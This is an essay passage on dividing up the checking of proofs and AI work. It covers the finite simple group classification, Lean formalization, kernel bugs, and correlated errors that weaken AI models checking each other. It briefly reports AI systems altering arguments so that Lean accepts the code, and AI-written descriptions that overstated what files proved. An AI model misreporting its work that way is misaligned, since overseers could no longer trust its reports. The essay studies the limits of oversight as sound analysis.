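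The defence is weaker for the classification than Easwaran supposed. He wrote that the proof had been published "in its entirety", but it relied on "well-known" results that nobody had written down. The defence also shows only that experts could have checked each step, not that they did. The sceptic therefore seems right about the proof as it stood before 2026. Group theorists could still reasonably believe the theorem, since they had a good deal of evidence for the list that did not come from the proof.

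### What a group of overseers would need

People who divide up the checking of an AI system's work will also have to draw conclusions from each other's silence. Silence is informative only if the checkers have enough time and a reason to report problems, including that they haven't finished. Whoever collects their reports also needs to be able to distinguish a part that someone checked without finding a problem from one that nobody has looked at. When a checker finds an error, everyone whose part relies on the faulty one has to hear about it and be willing to reopen work they thought was done.

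Someone also has to be responsible for how the parts fit together. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (López-Corona, 2026) proposes rules for teams that produce mathematics with AI. Someone should answer for each result that the conclusion depends on, and the team must be able to combine these people's judgements into a decision about whether to release the work. They must be able to reconstruct the decisive reasoning and have the authority to stop the release. Otherwise, López-Corona regards their oversight as ceremonial. He presents the rules as a design that still needs testing.

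In the classification, one person was responsible for the quasithin case, but nobody had the authority to stop the announcement that the proof was finished. Gorenstein, who made that announcement, came closest to being responsible for the whole proof. Someone with less invested in the announcement and the power to delay it might have been better suited to that role.

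## When does checking every part establish the whole?

Under López-Corona's rules, someone answers for how the parts of a result fit together. For a proof, fitting together has an exact meaning. If each part has its own checker, the parts together prove the final statement under these conditions:

- Each part is correct, given what it assumes.
- Every assumption is either an axiom or the conclusion of another part, in exactly the form in which the author uses it.
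- No part relies on itself, either directly or through a chain of other parts.
- The final statement is the one that people wanted.

This is enough to establish the whole. Since no part relies on itself, we can list the parts so that each comes after everything it relies on. The first part assumes only axioms, so its conclusion follows from the axioms. The second can assume only the axioms and that conclusion, so its conclusion follows from the axioms too. The same reasoning applies to each later part, down to the final statement, without anyone having to understand the whole.

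A checker who reads one part can confirm only that the part is correct given its assumptions. Somebody else has to check that other parts establish those assumptions, which requires comparing the parts' statements but not reading their proofs. Nobody did this properly for the classification of finite simple groups in the early 1980s, when group theorists relied on a theorem about quasithin groups that no finished part proved.

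### Two sound parts and a false theorem

Suppose a mathematician proves the lemma that 2ⁿ is greater than n² for every odd n above 3. The proof starts at n = 5, where 2ⁿ is 32 and n² is 25. Going from one odd number to the next multiplies 2ⁿ by 4 but n² by less than 2, so 2ⁿ stays larger. A checker reads the proof and approves it.

A colleague then uses the lemma to prove that 2ⁿ − n² is a positive odd number for every odd n. The difference is odd because 2ⁿ is even and n² is odd, and it is positive by the lemma. A second checker trusts the lemma, reads it as covering all odd n, and passes this part too. But at n = 3 the difference is 8 − 9 = −1, so the theorem is false.

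Each checker correctly judged the argument they read. The lemma is true, and the theorem does follow from the version of the lemma that the second checker had in mind. The mistake is in the interface between the lemma and the theorem, and trying a few examples might not have exposed it, since the difference is 1 at n = 1, 7 at n = 5 and 79 at n = 7. The proof also has a gap at n = 1, where the theorem holds but the lemma doesn't apply. The author could repair the theorem by excluding 3 and checking 1 separately.

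Terence Tao found a similar error while formalizing one of his own papers. A step required n − 3 to be positive, but he had assumed only that n was greater than 2, and he added a footnote to the published paper. In Lean, a condition like "n is above 3" is an input to the lemma, so anyone who uses the lemma must prove that the condition holds. That is impossible for n = 3, so Lean's kernel would reject the false theorem.

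The two forms of a statement can differ if somebody proves the connection between them. A lemma about all whole numbers above 4 would also cover the odd numbers above 3, because every odd number above 3 is above 4, but that is one more step to check. Sometimes proving the connection is a research problem, as it was for the groups with e(G) equal to 3 in the second-generation proof.

### Parts that rely on each other

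Suppose one author claims that 21 is a sum of two squares, citing a colleague's result that 84 is. The argument is valid. If 84 = a² + b², then a and b must both be even, because every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4 and 84 leaves 0. Halving a and b gives two numbers whose squares add up to 21. The colleague claims that 84 is a sum of two squares, citing the result about 21. This argument is also valid, because doubling two numbers multiplies the sum of their squares by 4. Each checker finds a valid argument and a citation to exactly the result the author needs, but neither 21 nor 84 is a sum of two squares.

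If two papers each relied on the other for support, somebody would soon notice. A circle of twenty papers by different authors would be much harder to notice, and nobody who read only one of them could detect it.

The classification can look circular because its proof assumes the theorem for every group smaller than the unknown group G. This is legitimate because each use of the assumption concerns a smaller group than the one before, and the sizes can't shrink forever. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, adds that deducing a property from a classification argument is not circular if the argument never used that property. His example is the number of elements in the Monster. One published derivation relies on a lot of information about other sporadic groups, while Höhn and a colleague computed the number directly. A note that a paper "uses the classification"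 is therefore too vague to rule out a circle, because somebody needs to know which results the paper uses.

### Properties that no part displays

Valid deduction is unusually well suited to split checking. If one checker confirms that A implies B and another confirms that B implies C, then A implies C, even if nobody checked both steps. In programming, types specify what kind of data a piece of software accepts and returns. Matching types give similar protection, but only against errors the types describe. They can stop one module from passing a date to another that expects a price. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave thruster data in US customary units and another treated the data as metric. Both programs handled the data as plain numbers, so the types didn't distinguish between the units.

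Some faults exist only in the whole. A proof by cases can have a sound argument for every case it lists and still omit one. Software can leak information even if each module passes a privacy review. If one module publishes the total pay of a ten-person department and another publishes the total for everyone except the manager, anyone can subtract to find the manager's pay. Someone planning a fraud could hire one person to design a bank-style web page, another to write a polite email about an account, and a third to set up a database. Each job would seem reasonable by itself, and a checker who saw only one would probably approve it.

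Split checking can still deal with such a fault if someone can state exactly what its absence means and give that statement to a checker. This works for missing cases because "these cases cover everything" is itself a statement that can be proved, and Lean requires an author who divides a proof into cases to prove it. Leaks are harder because someone has to decide in advance which combinations of published information to worry about. Nobody has an exact definition of a bad purpose, so judging whether the work has one still requires a person who sees enough of it to guess what it is for.

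### Formalization as split checking

Formalization is the strictest form of split checking. A Lean proof is a long expression, and Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to work out which statement the expression proves. Given a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, for example, the kernel accepts Q once it has confirmed that the two Ps match. The rule is the same whether P is about prime numbers or the rotations of a cube, so the kernel can check a step without understanding it.

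Mathematicians can therefore also build on results they don't understand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that by October 2026 Mathlib had more than 700 contributors and nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which an author can use in a new proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare using an existing theorem to buying a part off the shelf.

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 is a large-scale example of this. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a Columbia University platform that, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), breaks large theorems into small proof tasks and tracks which depend on which. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally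 commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics.

The platform gave each theorem its own entry and checked its proof using only the statements of the theorems the proof relied on, so a proof could pass before those theorems were proved. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the agents completed the last missing proof, and the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. An agent then told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

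The recheck the agent described covered almost exactly the conditions for combining parts. Each proof had to match its entry's statement and use no axioms except Lean's three standard ones and the entries it was supposed to rely on. The entries could not depend on one another in a circle. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built everything as a single project the day after. A separate tool then confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the one in a reference file.

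The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case without working it out. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The false lemma could not have produced a false theorem, because nobody could have finished its proof. But other agents might have built on it in the meantime and wasted a lot of work.

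The finished proof also contains a lot of repetition, a fault not visible in any single part. About two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition does not affect whether the theorem is proved, but it makes the code harder to maintain and reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated formalization effort but warns that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

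People who only wanted to rely on Fermat's Last Theorem had very little to read, because the theorem is about whole numbers and can be stated in one line of Lean. The proof uses much more advanced concepts, but a mistaken definition of one of them couldn't have changed the theorem's meaning, because the theorem's statement doesn't use that definition. Anyone reusing an intermediate result has to be more careful. The project's documentation warns that its versions of several famous theorems, including Ribet's and Mazur's, cover only what the proof needed and shouldn't be cited as the general theorems. Citing them that way would repeat the mistake in the example about odd numbers.

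### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

In a November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. An expert can usually answer this quickly when Mathlib already has the necessary definitions. When it doesn't, the statement alone can be very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

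The classification has the same problem. The file that states Axiom's theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that fix the theorem's meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

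This is good evidence against one type of mistake. If the code had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But a definition that is too broad could go unnoticed. In the extreme case, a family on the list might include every finite group, which would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless. A human checker with limited time should therefore probably start with the definitions of the infinite families.

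Höhn's work could also help, because he has constructed 15 of the sporadic groups in Lean separately from Axiom, and somebody could prove that the two versions match. Comparing the number of elements would be a cheaper test, since two different finite simple groups rarely have the same number. (That fact depends on the classification, but what is in doubt here is the wording of the formal theorem rather than the truth of the classification.)

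OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026 raised a simpler version of the problem. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. About 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The three papers that Buzzard reports as retracted had no Lean code and were retracted because of a sign error.

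Buzzard counted 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. A reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main theorem.

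Even when the statement matches, the Lean proof may differ from the printed one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up does not follow the written argument. To produce code that Lean accepts, an AI system can change an argument that doesn't work, so the accepted code shows that the theorem is true but not that the paper's proof is correct. Mathematicians can safely use the theorem, but if they take a lemma or a method from the written argument, they may be relying on something that nobody has checked.

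Bastounis and colleagues also prove that correctly resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. But this result covers all possible texts, and mathematicians resolve the ambiguities in particular texts all the time. The paper's examples of actual mistranslations seem more worrying than the theorem.

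### Does the code compile, and does it prove the theorem?

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can check. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

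Whether the proof passes the check also depends on the version of Lean. When the team moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, they had to change 26 percent of the proof files. This didn't affect the truth of the theorem, but anyone repeating the check needed either the old version of Lean or the repaired files.

Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Code can compile without proving anything, because Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. He points out that this would let mathematicians assume the Riemann hypothesis and rigorously formalize results that depend on it. The "sorry" also leaves a visible record of the gap.

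An author can also add an axiom, even a false one. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, and axioms that are harmless alone can cause a contradiction when combined. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Consistency is thus another property that checkers cannot establish one part at a time.

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that this list contains only the standard axioms and that the file with the proof is among those the computer builds. In September 2026, the list exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the proof exploited a flaw outside the kernel and that the list showed an extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the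 flaw completely within five days.

### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard's last question became pressing in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with help from AI, that appeared to show the conjecture was false. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate kernel by Chris Bailey, accepted the proof.

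The proof was wrong. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition. The software that normally prepares code for the kernel would have caught the problem, so an author could trigger the bug only by sending a definition to the kernel directly, which an honest author was unlikely to do by accident.

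Nanoda did make the missing check, but it had an unrelated bug. Bailey had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean's kernel, and the false proof passed an older copy. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's because its author had translated the relevant part from the official code. Running lean4lean alongside Lean's kernel would have looked like a second check, but it would not have caught a false proof that relied on this bug.

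Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that separate kernels are worth the effort. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. New evidence soon supported him when Lean's developers, with help from an OpenAI system that specializes in security, found several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

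Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command runs them all. One is Breitner's formally verified kernel, but de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) notes that bugs in the software used to build it could still let errors through. Breitner therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely to occur. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current way of running the extra kernels cannot handle projects that large.

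The rules of Lean's logic could be inconsistent, and then even a perfectly programmed kernel would accept false theorems. Logicians had already shown that the rules are consistent exactly when standard set theory, with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Mathematicians who trust the set theory therefore have no further reason to doubt Lean's rules for such statements.

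A small audit suggests that bugs are now a minor risk compared with bad descriptions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own website, most of whose content is written by AI agents. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems used an axiom that the site had said they avoided. After repairs, all six kernels that the site's agents ran accepted every file. But when the agents compared the files with the site's descriptions of them, they found that 13 descriptions overstated what the files proved. One site's review of its own work can't give a reliable error rate, but another kernel couldn't have caught any of these exaggerations.

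## How many errors get past many checkers?

Correct parts that fit together prove a theorem, but checkers sometimes approve flawed parts. Suppose a proof has 500 parts, each with a 99 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, and on average five are flawed. For 95 percent confidence in the whole proof, each part would need about a 99.99 percent chance of being sound, or about one flaw in 10,000 parts.

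The whole proof is more likely to be sound if flaws come in clusters. Suppose 50 authors write ten parts each, and each author has a 1 percent chance of getting all ten wrong and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each part is still 99 percent likely to be sound, but the chance that the whole proof is sound rises to about 60 percent.

A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, as the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem did. If only one flaw in 50 makes a theorem false, the theorem in the original example is about 90 percent likely to be true, even though its proof almost certainly contains a flaw. The one-in-50 figure is invented. Nobody knows the real figure for the classification, though none of Axiom's 34 deviations changed the list.

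### How often are published proofs wrong?

There is little evidence on how many errors get past many checkers. Mathematicians have collected many individual cases, and Bernstein keeps a running list in *Proof errors*. One entry is a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 and many people used until Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample in 2002. Another is a 2004 proof that an encryption scheme was secure. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and practical attacks on the scheme, which was an ISO standard. But a list of errors can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the unlisted papers are correct.

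Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, found a better source in the reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman reviewed 84 papers and was one of the few reviewers who read the papers carefully. By Lamport's count, Bergman reported a serious error in 28 of his reviews. In 11 of those he reported a false result, and in the other 17 he reported a serious error in the proof but did not report that the result was false.

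The sample is small and comes from one area of algebra. The count also depends on Lamport's judgement of which mistakes were serious. He went through the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and got the same count both times, though he admits to settling a borderline case so that the counts would match. Eight of those 51 reviews reported false results, and two of these results were false because they relied on papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. A referee who trusted the cited papers would probably have missed both.

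AI systems have made larger samples possible. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent papers from an unrefereed archive. It reported major errors in about 6 percent of the papers and easily repaired errors in another 30 percent. In a further 28 percent, the authors' meaning was clear but the theorem was false if read literally.

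These figures look lower than Lamport's, but a search for counterexamples can find only false statements, not bad proofs of true ones. The 6 percent is best compared with Bergman's 11 false results in 84 papers, or 13 percent. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers, and it flagged mistakes in five, all of which he confirmed. Rivin's *From Euler to Today* (2025) reports error rates between 4 and 14 percent, depending on the field, from an automated scan of tens of thousands of papers. These rates are hard to rely on because the paper gives the rate for one field as 0 percent in some places and 6.1 percent in others.

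All of these rates are far above one in 10,000. If a proof relied on 500 papers like those in Gehrunger's sample, about 30 would have a major error in a main theorem. The papers behind a famous proof probably have fewer such errors because more people study them. But Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) point out that mathematicians sometimes cite published results without checking the proofs, and Greiffenhagen found that referees typically don't read proofs line by line.

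### What does another checker add?

Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a result before they rely on it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this practice. Experts have different backgrounds and preferences, so they check a proof in different ways. Each expert who finds no errors therefore makes it less likely that the proof contains a substantial error.

Several fairly unreliable checkers could together make a very reliable system. Suppose a manuscript contains 100 errors and each checker finds 90 percent of them, whatever the others find. On average, one checker leaves 10 errors, two leave 1, and three leave 0.1, so after three checkers there is about a 10 percent chance that any error remains. In the 500-part proof, two such checkers would reduce the rate of flawed parts from one in 100 to one in 10,000, provided the authors repaired everything the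 checkers found.

Now suppose that 5 of the 100 errors lie in a blind spot shared by all the checkers, and that each checker still finds 90 percent of the other 95.

| Number of checkers | Errors left with no shared blind spot | Errors left with 5 in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | Almost none | 5 |

With the blind spot, checkers after the third catch almost no additional flaws. If 5 percent of flaws in the 500-part proof were in such a blind spot, no number of checkers could raise the chance of a completely sound proof above about 78 percent.

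Testing the checkers one at a time would give little warning of the blind spot. A single checker finds 90 errors without it and about 85 with it, a difference most people would consider small. Checking also raises the blind spot's share of the remaining errors, from 5 percent at the start to about 98 percent after three checkers. The errors left in a manuscript after many similar checks are therefore mostly ones that another similar check would miss.

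### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with a method called N-version programming. They had several teams each write a program from the same specification, then ran all the versions and accepted the majority's answer. Airbus used two programs to control the wing flaps of its A310, with a backup procedure in case they disagreed. Some engineers argued that two programs could also check each other during testing, because they were unlikely to contain identical faults.

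*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million.

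Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. Given how often each one failed, this would have happened in only about 127 tests if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. More than one student forgot one of these cases, an omission similar to the gaps in the classification.

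Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, as happens in the example with 100 errors.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Most of the programmers were students with little work experience, although the one most experienced in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had concluded only that several versions might still be worth having, but could be less reliable than engineers would calculate by assuming independence.

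The independence assumption would be hard to justify for the systems where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates these systems require.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, now that language models have made programs cheap to write. An AI model can also review a paper for less than a dollar, so the main question is how much a tenth review adds to the first.

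Multiple-choice tests suggest that adding more models as checkers may help little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On a 2026 test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

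Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since two models can choose the same especially tempting wrong option without having learned from the same source. But the cause makes little difference to an overseer who is counting votes. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

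Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading marks that answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of the answers from a Llama model from Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with known answers, the Llama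 model scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent.

The favouritism extended beyond related models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This trend is worrying for anyone who plans to use strong models to check each other. However, the models tested are now old, and both studies measured similarity on multiple-choice questions.

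The case for using several models is stronger when the task is finding errors in a document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model again found no new errors.

The systems did much better together on this task than in the vote on Colombian law because only one of them has to find an error. A person can then confirm the error that a checker points out, whereas nobody looking at 15 conflicting answers knows which model to believe. But confirming takes time, as the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many of the others were right.

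All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. If the 11 systems in his main comparison had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed about 0.02 of the 100 errors on average. Seven is a small number, and later models may do better. But the quasithin gap was also an omission, and human readers took years to notice it.

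AI checkers have also missed many errors in mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Two AI methods each checked papers from this collection up to eight times, and they missed about 40 percent of the known errors in all eight runs.

Adding a different kind of checker probably helps more than adding another of the same kind. The AI audit in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, although mathematicians had written them by hand and reviewed each one in depth. Nobody has found another mistake since the team released the corrected versions. The human reviewers were specialists who knew what to look for, so another round of human review might well have missed some of the same mistakes.

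If authors and overseers come to rely on similar models, the evidence will become harder to interpret. Gehrunger and his colleagues also searched 137 papers from August and September 2026, and the rate of major errors they found had fallen from about 6 percent to 1.5 percent. He thinks some authors had probably run an AI check and fixed what it found. But more than a quarter of papers in the archive acknowledged using AI by then, and he says a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that AI wrote. An overseer therefore can't tell from the error rate alone whether the papers have fewer errors or the checker is missing more of them.

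### Estimating what is left

An overseer who can't check everything might check a random sample. Suppose exactly one of the 500 parts has a fatal flaw, and the overseer checks 50 parts perfectly. The overseer has a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw, because 450 parts go unchecked. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the overseer would have to check 475 parts.

Random samples are much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single flaw. If 50 of the 500 parts were flawed, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. Finding no flaws in a sample that size is good evidence that fewer than about 30 parts are flawed. That might be reassuring for a survey of 500 unrelated papers, but a proof can fail because of one flawed part.

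When two people check the same material, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that the estimate can help engineers decide whether to inspect a document again.

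Suppose one checker finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 10 of the first checker's 20, which suggests the second checker catches about half of all errors. If 15 is about half, there are about 30 in total. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the general formula, which multiplies the two checkers' totals and divides by the number of errors they both found. Here that is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the checkers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unfound.

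The estimate is too low when both checkers find the same easy errors. Suppose there are 50 errors, of which 8 are obvious and 42 are subtle. Both checkers find all 8 obvious ones. The first also finds 12 subtle errors and the second finds 7, and if they find these independently, about 2 will be on both lists. The totals are again 20 and 15 with 10 in common, so the formula still gives 30, which implies that 5 errors remain when 25 actually do. Errors that neither checker can find make the estimate even worse, because they add to the true total without affecting the calculation.

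The estimate can also be too high. If one checker is good at finding wrong calculations and the other at finding wrong citations, their lists will have little in common. In practice, low estimates seem to be the bigger problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods it tested was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

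The formula fails when checking is split so that every checker reads a different part, because no error can appear on two lists and the formula divides by zero. To estimate how many errors the checkers have missed, an overseer has to give at least some parts to several people, who then have less time for the rest.

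## What coordination does split checking need?

Split checking involves several jobs that belong to no single part. Somebody has to divide the work, define the interfaces between parts, match checkers to parts, record what is actually finished, pass on corrections and maintain the overall plan. For example, two checkers' lists of errors can be compared only if somebody has given both checkers the same part, which neither can arrange alone. Gorenstein did much of this coordination informally for the classification of finite simple groups. Recent projects, mostly formalizations of large proofs, have done the same jobs in public, so it is easier to see how much work these jobs take.

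### The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try out a new way for large groups to do mathematics. The project's question was which simple algebraic laws imply which others. A law here is an equation about an operation, written ◇, that combines two elements of a set into a third. The commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One example is enough to show that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the operation is commutative but not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

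There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 22,028,942 possible implications. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that more than fifty contributors had settled all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37 percent are true.

The contributors could derive every answer from 10,657 proved implications and 586,925 refuted ones by chaining implications together and using a symmetry between laws, so they did not need a separate proof for each answer. 524 small multiplication tables refuted 96 percent of the false implications, but one refutation took several people several months and about 4,000 lines of Lean.

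Many of the contributors were strangers to each other, and some had no graduate training in mathematics. In an ordinary collaboration, collaborators read each other's work, and in earlier online projects moderators reviewed contributions. Neither approach was practical for 22 million statements. The organisers therefore accepted results only as Lean proofs, so they could use a stranger's proof once Lean's kernel had checked it. They also ran additional checkers in case a proof used a forbidden axiom or exploited a bug. These checks were worthwhile because many of the informal proofs contained nontrivial errors.

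The organisers also posted each task on an online board, where a contributor could claim it by leaving a comment. Software made sure that only one person held a task at a time and tested the submitted code. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked such claims by hand.

People still had to do a lot of the work. The organisers wrote the tasks, welcomed newcomers, helped contributors who got stuck and repaired the software. They also had to review the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean does not check whether those express what was intended. Bolan and colleagues compare the role to leading a large laboratory experiment, and they regret not having a team of maintainers from the start. Too few people were available to review early decisions, so contributors built their own version of a basic algebraic structure before realising that Mathlib already had one. By then, replacing their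 version did not seem worthwhile.

Lean also did not check the last step, in which separate programs combine the roughly 600,000 formalized results into the full set of 22 million answers. The step is simple and an error seems unlikely, but a claim about the whole project depends on those programs as well as on Lean's kernel.

### Recording what is finished

A blueprint breaks a proof into definitions and lemmas, states each one precisely, records which depend on which, and links each to its Lean code. A list of claimed results shows only who has announced what. By the early 1980s, such a list would have included Mason's quasithin theorem. A blueprint would also have included it, but with no proof attached, so anyone could have seen that the results relying on it were unfinished.

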